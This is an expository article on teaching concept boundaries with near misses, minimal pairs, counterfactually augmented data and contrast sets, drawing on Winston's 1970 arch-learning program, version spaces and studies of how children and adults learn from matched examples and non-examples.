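# Teaching concept boundaries with contrasting examples: near misses, minimal pairs and counterfactually augmented data

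## What a contrasting example is and what it can settle

A contrasting example is almost identical to another item, but one falls under a concept and the other does not. A stool can be a contrasting example for a chair, and a film review for a copy with a few words changed to turn praise into complaint. Linguists use contrasting examples to work out the sounds and grammar of a language, teachers use them to explain concepts, and AI researchers have used them since 1970 to train programs and, more recently, to test them. All of these uses start from the fact that a learner who sees only typical members of a concept can form a rule that fits every one of them and is still wrong.

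### A chair and a stool

STEMIE's *Chair*, an entry in a word list for people who teach young children, defines a chair as furniture for sitting on that has legs, a seat and a back. Suppose a learner who does not know the word sees four brown wooden chairs around a kitchen table. The definition fits them, but so do "wooden furniture", "anything brown with legs" and "anything one can sit on". Seeing more chairs like these would not help the learner tell which rule is right, because they fit all of them.

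Now someone saws the back off one chair and tells the learner that the resulting stool is not a chair. The three wrong rules all cover the stool, so the learner can drop them. "Brown wooden seat with a back" does not cover it, so the learner has no reason to drop that rule until they see a chair of another colour or material.

Suppose the learner notes ten features of the first chair, and the right rule is a list of the features that a chair must have. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible lists, and the first chair fits them all. The stool lacks only the back, so it rules out the half of the lists that don't require one and leaves 512. A chest isn't a chair either, but it lacks the back, the seat and the legs. On its own, it rules out only the 128 lists that require none of those three features. That leaves 896, and the learner knows that a chair needs at least one of the three but can't tell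 which. A grey metal chair, as a second example, rules out every list that requires brown or wood, which is three quarters of the original 1,024. A non-example is therefore most useful when it differs from an example in one feature, whereas a further example is most useful when it differs in many. Cardiff University's *A Blocks World Learning Example*, a page of course notes on machine learning, describes a learner that widens a definition to include new examples and narrows it to exclude near misses.

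*What Direct Instruction is*, an online essay about a scripted method of teaching, goes further and says that positive examples alone can never demonstrate a concept. This is right under the counting above, because the empty list of requirements, which makes everything a chair, fits any number of chairs.

The counting assumes that the learner already notices the back as a feature and that the concept consists of a list of requirements, as with triangles and prime numbers. Teaching material from the University of Illinois uses the chair as an example of a concept without such a list, because people recognise chairs by typical features, most of which any given chair will have. For a concept like this, the stool shows that the back matters to this chair, given its other features, but not that every chair needs one.

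### Five terms

The stool is a near miss, meaning that one or very few differences make it a non-example of the concept. The term comes from Patrick Winston, whose 1970 program learned what an arch is from structures of toy blocks.

A minimal pair is two items that differ in only one respect, and that difference changes their meaning or label. Linguists use "pat" and "bat" to show that p and b are separate sounds in English. Neither word is a failed version of the other, whereas in a lesson about chairs, a stool serves as an example of what is not a chair.

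A counterfactual edit is the smallest coherent change to an example that makes a different label correct. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to make such edits to film reviews and sentence pairs. The new label had to apply, the text had to stay coherent, and workers could make no unnecessary changes. Counterfactually augmented data (CAD) is training data that combines original examples with their counterfactual edits.

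A contrast set is a group of small edits to one test item, most of which change its label. Researchers use it to test a model near the boundary. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) defines the idea formally. For a test item x, a measure of distance d and a small radius ε, the local boundary around x consists of all items x′ with d(x, x′) < ε, each with its correct label y′. A contrast set is any sample from this local boundary, usually one where y′ differs from the label of x. In practice nobody has a satisfactory d for sentences, so the researchers relied on expert judgement of what counts as a small change. One of their items is a true sentence about two photographs, which says that two similarly coloured chow dogs stand face to face. Changing "dogs" to "cats", "two" to "three", or "similarly" to "differently" makes it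 false. They score a model by its contrast consistency, the share of sets in which it answers the original and every edit correctly.

Near misses, minimal pairs and counterfactually augmented data all use examples with known labels and one controlled difference between them. They vary in who makes them and for what purpose.

| Term | Usual maker | Usual purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | A teacher who already knows the concept | Teaching a person or a program |
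| Minimal pair | A linguist, who finds it in a language or composes it | Evidence about the language; also drills and tests |
| Counterfactual edits, collected as CAD | Crowd workers who revise existing texts | Training a model |
| Contrast set | The authors of the dataset | Testing a model |

Gardner and colleagues kept their contrast sets out of the training data because a model trained on similar edits could pick up new shortcuts from them. They also point out that a contrast set can show that a model has the boundary in the wrong place, but can't show that the boundary is right, because a model that passes may still have it wrong at some nearby point that no annotator thought to try.

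### Edits that leave the label alone

A label-preserving edit changes an example without changing its correct label. A chair painted green, for instance, is still a chair. Kaushik and colleagues cite research in which programmers changed "the doctor ran because he is late" to "the doctor ran because she is late" so that a model would not tie professions to one sex. A learner can find out which features matter from label-changing edits and which do not from label-preserving ones. A learner given only label-changing edits would never see two nearly identical examples with the same label.

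Adversarial examples are easy to confuse with both. An attacker makes one by changing an input so that a particular model changes its answer while the correct label stays the same. If a program takes the green chair for a table, the chair is an adversarial example for that program, but not for one that still recognises it as a chair. Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples almost the methodological opposite of contrast sets, and they advise annotators to write contrast sets without looking at any model's answers, so that one model's quirks do not shape the test. An adversarial example exposes a model that changes its answer when it should not, whereas a label-changing edit exposes a model that keeps its answer when the correct one has changed.

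### Seagulls, beaches and misleading tests

Most photographs of seagulls have a beach in them. A program that learns to recognise gulls from such photographs can do well by relying on the sand, but as Kaushik and colleagues put it, "the beach is not what makes a seagull a seagull". They add that standard statistical learning gives no reason to reject sand as a feature, because it requires only that features predict the label, and sand and wings both do. They instead define a feature as spurious if intervening to change it would not affect whether the label applies. Moving the gull to a car park leaves the label correct, but replacing it with a pigeon on the same sand does not.

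Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, instead use stability to distinguish robust features from spurious ones. A robust feature keeps the same relation to the label wherever people apply the concept. A spurious feature goes with the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. The two criteria agree for gulls and beaches, and stability has the practical advantage that researchers can check it by collecting data from somewhere else.

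Counterfactual edits can make a spurious feature equally common in both classes. Suppose 90 of 100 gull photographs show sand, and an editor makes a copy of each photograph with the gull replaced by a pigeon. Then 90 of the 100 pigeon photographs also show sand, so sand no longer helps tell the birds apart. This works even if the editor never notices the sand.

Ordinary tests tend to miss such problems. Researchers usually collect one body of data and set aside a random part for testing. In this in-distribution test, the gulls stand on the same beaches as in training, so a program that detects sand passes. An out-of-distribution test uses data from a different source or of a different kind, such as gulls on rubbish tips. A contrast set keeps the subject matter and style of the original test items, along with most of their accidental clues, but changes the correct answer.

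Models can score much lower on contrasting examples than on the original test. Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested models that were at or near the best of 2020. Scores fell on all ten, by between 4.6 and 25.7 points. On film reviews the model dropped from 93.8% to 84.2%. The researchers also tested themselves on edits that others in the team had written, and went from 94.3% to 93.9%, so the edited reviews were hardly more difficult for a human reader. (On one of the four datasets where they made this check, their score fell by 6.8 points, so some of the sets probably were harder.) The most telling case involves a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders" the last phrase belongs to "talks"; in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". The parser scored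 95.7% on a standard benchmark, but it handled both the original and the edit correctly in only 17.3% of such sets. In effect, it defaulted to one attachment and hardly used the words after "with".

### Sentence pairs with three labels

Much of the research on contrasting examples in text uses natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed crowd workers a photograph's caption and asked them to write one new caption of each kind. Their instructions used the premise "Two dogs are running through a field."

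- Entailment, where the hypothesis is definitely true: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral, where it might be true: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction, where it cannot be true: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

The sentences contradict each other only if we assume they describe the same photograph, since other pets may well be sitting on a couch elsewhere. Even a task this simple depends on annotators sharing that convention.

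NLI suits counterfactual editing because changing a word or two in a sentence can change its label. One premise in the data of Kaushik and colleagues describes an older man with glasses who raises his eyebrows in surprise. "The man has no glasses" contradicts this premise, "The man wears glasses" follows from it, and "The man wears bifocals" is neutral because the glasses could be of another kind.

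Natural language inference also has spurious cues. In SNLI, the Stanford corpus that Bowman and colleagues built, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in entailed hypotheses and often occur in contradictory ones. Kaushik and colleagues cite earlier findings that a classifier can label about 69% of the pairs correctly from the hypothesis alone, compared with about a third by guessing. A classifier that never sees the premise cannot be using the relation between the two sentences, so most of its advantage over guessing must come from habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses.

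Researchers often use a second corpus, MultiNLI, for out-of-distribution tests. *Lost in Inference* (2024) reports that SNLI has about 570,000 pairs, all with image captions as premises, while MultiNLI takes its premises from nine sources of written and spoken American English. The language in MultiNLI is therefore quite different from the captions a model learns from in SNLI, though the three labels mean the same in both.

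### Three questions for every case

Ideally, the two examples in a pair differ in only one feature, so the learner can attribute the change of label to it. Real edits usually change more than one. Sawing the back off a chair also makes it lower and lighter, so a learner who sees only that pair could just as well conclude that chairs are tall or heavy.

Contrasting pairs teach only the features that vary between their two sides. A teacher who presents twenty backless chairs teaches students about the back of a chair but nothing about the seat. Joshi and He give the example of a premise about a lady whose two children are eating a pizza. An editor can turn an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking", or by changing "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the number words stay the same on both sides of every pair, so they appear uninformative to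 the model.

Williams and Roop (2025), in *Instruction consisting of a rule and set of examples and nonexamples*, describe a set designed to avoid this. It has two examples that differ in every inessential feature, followed by non-examples that each lack exactly one essential feature. Their concept, an abstract figure, had twelve features, three of them essential. By the counting used for the chair, 4,096 lists of requirements fit the first example. The second example reduces these to eight, and three near misses reduce them to one.

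A contrasting example needs someone who can guarantee its label. Williams and Roop invented their figure, so they could decide where its boundary lay. Gardner and colleagues wanted the people who built each dataset to write its contrast sets, because crowd workers might not grasp what the dataset was meant to capture. Kaushik and colleagues gave each revised sentence pair to three more workers and went by the majority, checking the pair themselves when the three disagreed. Nobody can guarantee the label for a bar stool with a back only a hand's breadth high. One teacher will present it as a chair and another as a near miss, and a pupil taught by both will be no surer than before how a back affects whether something is a chair.

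## Winston's arch program, 1970

*Learning structural descriptions from examples*, Patrick Winston's 1970 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), presented a program that learned what an arch is from a handful of toy-block scenes, some of them near misses. With toy blocks, one person can decide what counts as an arch and so guarantee that every example is labeled correctly. Forty years later, in *Learning*, a lecture to MIT students, Winston recalled that earlier learning programs had needed thousands of examples and gained very little from each. His own program made a definite change to its description of an arch after every example.

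### From a drawing to a network

The program first had to turn a picture of blocks into a description it could compare with those of other pictures. *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky and Papert, 1971) describes the process. The program found relations between regions of the picture, grouped the regions into objects, and built a network. The nodes represented objects and classes of object, such as "brick", and labelled arrows between them represented relations, such as "supports". Winston had built in the ability to recognise support and contact, so the program did not have to learn what they were.

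*The Winston-Plotkin-Young-Linz Learning Program* (Bundy, 1981) documents a later reconstruction, in which the user types in much the same information as a list. Its arch consists of blocks a, b and c. Blocks a and b stand upright, with a to the left of b, and each touches and supports c, which lies flat.

The network leaves out many details. Winston's examples are surface blemishes, the height of the blocks and what they are made of. Two arches that look quite different can therefore have the same network, in which case the program treats them as identical.

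To compare two scenes, the program pairs the nodes that seem to correspond, builds a new network from the pairs, and attaches a note to each pair describing how its two nodes differ. This network has the same format as a scene description, so the program can process both with the same routines.

### The lesson

In the lecture, the teacher begins with an arch that has two upright posts and a brick across the top. The program stores the network for this example as its initial description of an arch, but it cannot yet distinguish the parts that matter from those that don't.

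The teacher next shows a near miss in which the top no longer rests on the posts. Both "supports" arrows are missing, so the comparison finds the same kind of difference in two places. Because the teacher has labelled the scene as not an arch, the program changes "supports" to "must support" in its stored description, and a scene without those relations can no longer match.

The teacher then puts the top back, pushes the posts together, and labels this scene as not an arch either. The scene's network contains everything in the stored description plus a new relation, "touches", between the posts, so the program adds "must not touch" to the description. It could hardly have learned this from the first arch alone, because that arch's network had no entry for contact between the posts.

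Minsky and Papert give the two near misses in the opposite order. In their account, the program compares the scene in which the posts touch to the structures it already knows, such as tables and towers, and classifies it as an arch because that is the closest match. The teacher's label then corrects a mistake the program has made.

Finally, the teacher shows an arch with a wedge on top instead of a brick, so the program must now allow both shapes. Minsky and Papert point out that it could have recorded "brick or wedge", the most cautious choice. Instead it chose "prism", the smallest class in its hierarchy that contains both. If the top had been a pyramid, the smallest available class would have been "object", which covers every body the program can describe. In the lecture, Winston draws a hierarchy with a "brick or wedge" class directly above the two shapes, so the program generalizes only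 that far. The same rule can therefore give a narrow or a very wide concept, depending on which classes someone put into the hierarchy beforehand.

The lecture includes two arches with painted tops. After the arch with a red top, the program replaces "white" with "red or white". After the one with a blue top, it lets the top have any colour if red, white and blue are the only colours in its world. Winston credits the computer scientist Ryszard Michalski with the names for these changes: "require link" and "forbid link" for the near misses, and "extend set", "drop link" and "climb tree" for the colours and the wedge.

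Minsky and Papert sum up the result as a prismatic body on two upright blocks that do not touch each other. They concede that this isn't quite an adult's idea of an arch, because it doesn't explicitly include a passage or hole. If someone fills the gap with a third block, the posts still don't touch each other and still support the top, so the description fits even though nothing can pass through. The teacher would have to think of another near miss to exclude this scene.

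### Why a near miss should differ in one respect

Suppose the teacher skips a step and shows a non-arch in which the posts touch and the top lies on the floor. As with the chest that wasn't a chair, the program can't determine which difference matters. It could require the posts to support the top, forbid them from touching, or do both. Doing both happens to be right here, but if the second difference had been a blue top, acting on both differences would have ruled out blue arches.

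Minsky and Papert explain that the program chose between differences by ranking their importance, and that in a world of blocks, support and contact ought to come before colour and particular shapes. With such a ranking, it could treat the touching posts as the relevant difference and ignore the paint. That choice would rest on the programmer's beliefs about blocks, not on evidence from the scene. They warn that other subjects may need a different ranking, and that with the wrong one, learning would be slow or go wrong.

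If an arch differs from the stored description in five ways, all five differences must be harmless, because the scene is still an arch. Barnwell (2018), in *Using Near Misses to Teach Concepts to a Human Intelligence System*, a master's thesis that Winston supervised, notes that Winston's program could learn from a positive example with any number of differences from the description. Only non-examples had to be close to it.

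Closeness also helps the program match the blocks in a new scene with those in the stored description. The reconstruction that Bundy documents tries every possible pairing, scores each by how much the relations disagree, and picks the one with the lowest score. This assumes that even a non-example is almost an example. Three blocks allow six pairings, and nine allow 362,880. If a scene is nothing like an arch, the lowest-scoring pairing may match the top with a post, which makes the list of differences useless.

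Whether two scenes differ in only one respect depends on how they are described. Moving the arch's top to the floor removes two support relations, which the program treats as a single kind of difference. The move also makes the whole structure lower, but the program ignores this because its network does not record height. Winston made that choice when he designed the network, so he had done part of the teaching before showing the program any examples.

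### What the program trusts its teacher to do

The teacher has to choose the right scenes and present them in a sensible order. For example, a near miss might have touching posts and a blue top. If every arch so far has been white, the program finds two differences. If it has already seen arches in every colour, it finds only one and can learn from the scene. Minsky and Papert say that the wrong order could put the program, or a child, "irreparably off the track", so that it might have to restart from an earlier stage.

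In his lecture, Winston discusses this dependence in terms of "felicity conditions", agreements between a teacher and a student that make learning possible. Barnwell traces the term to Kurt VanLehn's 1983 work. Winston wants the teacher to know what the student already knows and how the student learns. For example, a third-grader with a limited memory needs examples in sequence, while a computer can take them all in at once. The teacher also has to consider whether the student can use what they learn. Winston illustrates this with a grammatical sentence that his students can understand once he explains it but can't follow at normal reading speed. The student has to trust that the teacher isn't lying.

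Winston pictures the student's knowledge as an area with an advancing edge. If a mistake is about something well inside the area, a reminder is enough. If it depends on something far outside, the teacher can only promise to get to it later. An explanation helps most with mistakes at the edge, because the student already knows everything needed to understand the correction.

Barnwell turned this idea into a strict rule for his own program, STUDENT, which learns concepts from short English sentences. STUDENT changes its description of a concept only if it has misclassified the new sentence and exactly one change would correct the error. Otherwise it reports that it has learned nothing. Unlike Winston's program, it applies this restriction to positive examples as well, because Barnwell thinks human teachers also change one main thing at a time.

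He taught STUDENT "revenge" with four sentences. In the first, Mary harms Sue, which leads Sue to harm Mary. Two more positive examples put other people in the two roles, and STUDENT infers that anyone can fill them. In the last, a near miss, Sue harms Mary accidentally, and STUDENT learns to reject accidental harm. Barnwell's introduction also raises harder cases, such as whether a cruel remark counts as harm and whether a person can take revenge for a slap to their lover. The four sentences don't settle these cases, and a teacher would have to decide how to label them before teaching them.

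Under Barnwell's version of the felicity conditions, a student who trusts the teacher can learn the wrong concept. He says a teacher should not introduce rectangles with a square, because the student may think the sides have to be equal. But he also says the student should assume that any interesting feature of an example is relevant, since the teacher must have chosen it for a reason. This assumption helps the student learn faster from a careful teacher, but if a careless teacher starts with a square, the student will take the equal sides for part of the concept. A more suspicious student would wait for another rectangle. Barnwell accepts this risk and says that STUDENT will probably form a wrong description if the teacher breaks the agreement.

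### Counting the rules that are left

In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell introduced the version space as a way to track what a lesson has settled. It is the set of all rules consistent with the examples so far. Each new example removes the rules that would mislabel it. When only one rule is left, the learner has identified the concept, provided the right rule was in the original set.

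If a block scene has ten yes/no features and each rule requires some subset of them, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible rules, as with the chair. In this example, the right rule requires three features: the posts support the top, there is a gap between the posts, and the posts are upright. The other seven, such as a red top or a fourth block, are irrelevant. A good teacher starts with an arch that has the three required features and none of the others.

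| Scene | Label | Rules left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1,024 |
| Support, gap and upright posts, with none of the other seven features | Arch | 8 |
| The same without support | Not an arch | 4 |
| The same without a gap | Not an arch | 2 |
| The same without upright posts | Not an arch | 1 |

The first scene eliminates every rule that requires any of the seven irrelevant features, which leaves 2^3 = 8 rules, one for each subset of the other three features. Each near miss then halves the number of remaining rules, as the stool did in the chair example. A scene that lacked both support and a gap would have eliminated only two of the eight.

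Mitchell's method stores only the most specific and the most general rules that still fit the examples, because every other surviving rule lies between them. After the first arch, the most specific rule requires all three features and the most general requires none. Each near miss adds a requirement to the general rule until it is identical to the specific one. The scene that lacks both support and a gap would produce two most general rules, one requiring support and one requiring a gap, and the learner would have to keep both until another example ruled one out.

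In 1977, Young, Plotkin and Linz used a similar idea in the reconstruction that Bundy documents. Their program arranges the possibilities for each relation in a tree and keeps an upper and a lower bound on it. In the tree for contact, two blocks are either separate or touching, and touching blocks either "marry" or "abut". If the top marries a post in the first arch, the lower bound starts at "marries" and the upper bound starts at the root of the tree, which allows anything. A scene where the top abuts the post then falls in the grey area between the bounds. If the user says the scene is an arch, the program raises the lower bound to "touching". If not, it lowers the upper bound to exclude "abuts". When the bounds meet for every relation, the program reports that it has learned the concept.

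Winston's program had only one description, so it could not mark a case as undecided. Minsky and Papert expect it to accept arches with posts of other shapes, because no near miss has marked the shape of the posts as a requirement. It would accept them even though its teacher had never shown whether other shapes are allowed. The reconstruction can at least detect that its examples leave such a case undecided.

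The order of the examples also doesn't affect a version space, because a given example removes the same rules whenever it appears. A program that stores a single description has to choose one interpretation as it goes, and a badly placed example can lead it to choose the wrong one.

Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns later asked how few examples a teacher needs if the student only discards rules that are inconsistent with the examples. The teaching dimension of a rule is the smallest number of examples that eliminates every other rule in the set. The teaching dimension of the whole set is the largest teaching dimension of any rule in it.

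The shortest lesson that teaches the arch rule has three near misses and one positive example, four in total. A rule that requires a gap and upright posts but not support differs from the right rule only on scenes that have a gap and upright posts but no support, so the teacher has to show one of those. The same argument applies to the other two required features, and each feature needs its own scene. The positive example is necessary because non-examples alone can't rule out a rule that also requires a red top.

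A rule that requires k of the ten features takes k + 1 examples to teach, unless it requires all ten. That rule takes ten near misses and no positive example, because an arch with all ten features would fit every rule in the set. The teaching dimension of the whole set is therefore ten.

By this argument, a near miss can differ from the arch in irrelevant ways, as long as it lacks exactly one required feature. Once the first arch has shown that colour doesn't matter, a scene without support can have a red top and still remove the same four rules. The teacher's main contribution is choosing such scenes. If the scenes were random, with each feature present half the time, a given kind of near miss for the arch would turn up once in eight scenes. Seeing all three kinds would take about 15 scenes on average, and many more if the rule had more requirements.

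### Objections and later programs

Like the count for the chair, all these counts assume that the learner can already describe every relevant feature. If an arch also had to be made of stone, a program that doesn't record material would eventually receive two scenes with identical descriptions and different labels. Bundy says that when the reconstruction receives evidence that appears contradictory to it, it tries to remake an earlier choice and will then "collapse in a heap". Its user also has to supply the trees of relations and list the ones that are relevant to arches, which is a large hint. When Dietterich and Michalski reviewed Winston's program alongside several other methods in 1981, one of their criteria was whether a method could create descriptive terms that were not in the input.

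Minsky and Papert's partial reply is that the program can describe later scenes using the concepts it has already learned. Before it has learned about arches, its description of a scene with nine blocks is an almost useless tangle of relations. Afterwards it can describe the scene as an arrangement of arches, which is much shorter. But the new concept only combines terms the program already had, so no number of example arches would teach it to describe a block as stone.

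Minsky and Papert also argue that a learner can do without a teacher. A child might build structures for a toy car to drive through. The arch works well, the car can't get between touching posts, and the structure without a supported top is too easy to be interesting. The child gets much the same labels as Winston's program, but from the game instead of a teacher. However, the child must invent plausible structures and work out why a structure failed, and Minsky and Papert doubt that four attempts would be enough. The learner must also find the near misses, and a learner who doesn't yet know the concept can't easily tell which ones are missing.

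Michalski's program, a more practical alternative, received all the examples and non-examples together. It started from one positive example, applied the same kinds of change that Winston's program made, and looked for a description that covered more of the positive examples and fewer of the negative ones. Since the number of possible changes is huge, it kept only a few of the best descriptions at each step. In the lecture, Winston shows two groups of toy trains that the program could tell apart by a short car with a closed top, which every train in one group had. He says the program also produced better descriptions of soybean diseases than those in the plant pathology books. With enough varied data, a search can replace the carefully ordered lesson, though someone still has to label the data correctly.

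Either-or concepts are a deeper problem for rules that consist of requirements. Suppose a scene belongs to a concept if it has a red top or a fourth block. One positive example has only the red top, so the rule can't require a fourth block. Another has only the fourth block, so the rule can't require a red top. The only rule left is the one that requires nothing, and the first non-example eliminates it, leaving the version space empty even though every label was correct. Climbing a hierarchy of classes helps only if the hierarchy contains a class that covers the right alternatives and little else.

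Allowing every possible either-or rule would not solve this. Ten yes/no features allow 1,024 scenes, and with unrestricted rules, any assignment of labels to those scenes is a possible concept. Each example then determines only its own label, so the teacher has to show all 1,024. Four examples are enough for the arch because the program considers only concepts that are lists of requirements. A program for either-or concepts needs some other restriction, such as a limit on the number of alternatives.

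*Generating and Generalizing Models of Visual Objects* (Connell and Brady, 1985) describes a program that could learn either-or concepts from positive examples alone. The program turned images of two-dimensional shapes into networks and learned from these with a heavily modified version of a later program by Winston. *Knowledge Acquisition from Structural Descriptions* (Hayes-Roth and McDermott, 1976) had already proposed interference matching as a rival to Winston's method. It describes a concept by the relations that two or more examples have in common.

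These programs are consistent with the argument that positive examples leave several rules possible. In the lesson above, one arch leaves eight possible rules, and a learner that always adopts the strictest will pick the one with all three requirements. That choice is correct, but only because of the learner's policy, since the arch fits the other seven rules equally well. The policy is reasonable if the positive examples vary enough to rule out accidental features, such as the brown wood of the four kitchen chairs.

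A program that learns by collecting the relations all its examples share can also miss features that consist in the absence of something. Every arch in Winston's lesson has a gap between the posts, but his network represents the gap only by leaving out "touches", so such a program would find support but not the gap. The reconstruction avoids this because its tree for contact includes "separate" as its own option, which the program assumes when the user mentions no contact. Someone had to realise that separation might matter and add it to the tree. In Winston's lesson, the teacher showed that it matters by pushing the posts together.

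## Teaching people with matched examples and non-examples

Winston's program compared two scenes arrow by arrow, so it couldn't overlook a difference that its networks recorded. A child who sees an arch and a near miss may look only at the paint. A non-example can leave several explanations open for a program or a person, but it can also fail with a person who never notices the difference that matters.

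### Adverbs with and without non-examples

In *Effects of negative instances in concept acquisition using a verbal learning task*, Tennyson (1973) taught 260 seventh-graders from three school districts what an adverb is. He varied the difficulty of the sentences and how closely the examples and non-examples resembled each other in irrelevant respects. A closely matched pair might be "She sang softly" and "She sang a soft song", where only the first contains an adverb.

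Tennyson designed his sets of sentences to cause particular mistakes. A student who overgeneralises accepts words that aren't adverbs, for example "friendly" because it ends in -ly. A student who undergeneralises rejects real adverbs such as "soon". A student with a misconception sorts words by something irrelevant, such as whether they come at the end of the sentence. The students made the mistakes he had predicted, so a teacher's choice of sentences can lead a class to a specific wrong boundary.

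In a second experiment, Tennyson took the non-examples out of all six versions of the lesson, and the students answered the test at random. This is a worse result than the counting argument predicts. Someone who has seen only adverbs has no reason to reject any word, so they might accept everything. Random answers suggest that the students hadn't found any rule. However, removing the non-examples presumably also left them with fewer sentences to learn from. The second experiment also supports only the claim that students need non-examples of some kind, so the evidence that the match matters comes from the first.

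### Two model buildings

According to structural alignment theory, developed by the psychologist Dedre Gentner and others, people compare two things by first pairing up the parts that play the same role in each. This makes differences between paired parts, called alignable differences, easy to notice. Someone comparing a car with a van pairs the doors with the doors and soon sees that the van's slide. If the theory is right, people should find a difference more easily when the two things are otherwise very similar.

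In *Rapid Learning in a Children's Museum via Analogical Comparison*, Gentner, Levine and colleagues (2015) tested this at the Chicago Children's Museum, where families build model skyscrapers out of girders and beams. The towers often wobble because a rectangle can lean over without any of its sides changing length. A diagonal brace divides the rectangle into triangles, which keep their shape. Young children rarely think of adding one and tend to add horizontal and vertical pieces instead.

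The researchers randomly assigned children aged six to eight to three groups. Children in two of the groups spent two or three minutes with a pair of model buildings, one with diagonal braces and one with horizontal beams in the same area. Each child guessed which building was stronger and wiggled both to find out, and the experimenter told them which one was stable, but not why. One group had an easy pair, in which the buildings differed only in the direction of those beams. The other had a hard pair, in which the buildings also differed in width and one had beams sticking out. The third group had no training.

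The horizontal beams were a good contrast. If the weak building had simply lacked a piece, as the stool lacks a back, a child could have concluded that more beams make a stronger building.

Later, each child had to repair a wobbly frame with one long beam. Children who had seen the easy pair were the most likely to place it diagonally. After allowing for age and sex, their odds of success were about 2.7 times those of children who had seen the hard pair and 4.4 times those of children without training. The hard pair gave no reliable advantage over no training. Northwestern University's *Wobbly No More* (2015), a news release, reports that over 80% of the eight-year-olds succeeded after the easy pair and 60% after the hard one, while those without training did no better than chance. But the study included only 33 eight-year-olds, about eleven per group, and found no reliable evidence that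 the benefit of training depended on age.

The researchers analysed data from 110 children and excluded 29 others, including eight who still picked the wrong building after wiggling both. Only trained children could fail in this way, so excluding those eight slightly favours the trained groups.

Between the training and the repair, the children built a skyscraper with their families, and in this task the hard pair worked as well as the easy one. Among the 91 children with usable video, 8 of 30 placed a diagonal brace on their own after the easy pair, 12 of 31 after the hard pair and 2 of 30 without training. Of the 12 children in the hard-pair group who placed a brace, 10 did so after a parent had used a word such as "diagonal" or "criss-cross", compared with 2 of the 8 in the easy-pair group. Perhaps the hard pair worked as well here because a word can direct a child's attention to a difference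 that the pair doesn't make obvious. The numbers are small and the researchers didn't control what parents said, so they treat this only as a hint.

Gentner and colleagues attribute the advantage of the easy pair to alignment. They also considered a simpler explanation, that the hard pair had more differences to choose from. A child who saw a wide, stable building next to a narrow, wobbly one could reasonably have concluded that width made the building stable. Winston avoided this ambiguity by changing one thing at a time. The researchers couldn't rule out the simpler explanation in the museum, though they cite experiments in which adults noticed differences more easily in similar pairs even when the number of differences couldn't account for it. Both explanations support teaching with examples that keep everything but the important feature constant.

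### How far the learning carries over

The children applied what they had learned to two structures they hadn't seen before, but on the same visit and with the same building kit. The researchers accept that the children may have gained only a narrow idea about model buildings, and they leave open how long the learning lasts.

*Learning Through Case Comparisons* (Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn, 2013) combines 336 tests from 57 experiments. On average, learners who compared cases scored half a standard deviation higher than those who studied cases one at a time, saw a single case or had ordinary teaching (d = 0.50, 95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.56). If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner who compared cases would score higher than about 69% of the others. Each experiment contributed about six tests, presumably often on the same people, so the confidence interval may be too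 narrow.

Many of the experiments behind this figure compared two members of the same category, so it doesn't measure the effect of near misses. In one, four-year-olds learned the made-up word "blicket" from either one hat or two. Those who had seen both a baseball cap and a fedora were more willing to use the word for a sombrero than for a similarly shaped igloo. Those who had seen only one hat remained unsure. Like the grey metal chair in the counting example, the two hats showed which features could change.

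Comparison can also lead learners to the wrong feature. Alfieri and colleagues point out that a child who compares a bicycle with a tricycle could decide that they share round parts in a metal frame, and put eyeglasses in the same category. The intended answer was a skateboard, because all three are for getting around. A bicycle and a tricycle match closely, but the pair alone doesn't show which of their many similarities defines the category.

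Alfieri and colleagues examined 15 possible influences on how much people learned, and four were reliably associated with it. Gains were larger when the material was perceptual, when learners looked for similarities, when they received the general principle after comparing the cases, and when the test came immediately. The result for similarities can fit with using contrasting examples, because under structural alignment people need to find what two things share before they can see how they differ. The result for immediate tests is more worrying for teachers, who want lessons to last. Both results come from comparing different experiments, which also differed in other ways, so they are weaker evidence than a direct trial.

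Some direct evidence on when to give the principle comes from *Practicing versus inventing with contrasting cases* (Schwartz, Chase and colleagues, 2011). In two studies, the first with 128 students, adolescents learning physics heard the relevant ideas either before or after working on problems. The researchers conclude that telling students first can undermine their learning of the problems' underlying structure, which then leads to poor transfer. A student who already has the formula can apply it to each case without asking why the cases differ.

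Similarity between examples helps beginners but may limit them later. A child who has seen only the easy pair of buildings has no evidence about bookshelves or bridges. Gentner and colleagues cite Goldstone and Son (2005), who found that college students transferred a principle better when lessons began with closely similar, concrete cases and moved on to more abstract comparisons.

### Which examples people choose when they teach

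Researchers designed all these lessons, but in *How Do Humans Teach* (Khan, Zhu and Mutlu, 2011), 31 people chose their own examples to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant arranged photographs of objects along a ruler, from a building at one end to a toothbrush at the other, and wrote "graspable" or "not graspable" on the back of each. They then showed the robot as few photographs as they thought necessary and told it the label for each one. The participants didn't know that the robot only followed movements with its gaze and learned nothing.

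In theory, if the robot knows that graspability has a single cutoff along the ruler, the teacher needs to show only two cards, the least graspable object that still counts and the most graspable one that doesn't. The teaching dimension of this rule is therefore two, and both cards lie at the boundary. Curriculum learning, the practice of moving from easy examples to hard ones, recommends starting at the ends of the ruler instead.

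None of the participants started at the boundary. Twenty began with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable and five with another object. They used about eight cards on average. Khan and colleagues classified 14 sequences as starting at the two extremes and moving toward the boundary, and another 14 as moving along the ruler in one direction. The remaining three participants showed only graspable objects. All three were in the group that could explain their choices in ordinary language, so they may have felt that stating a rule made non-examples unnecessary.

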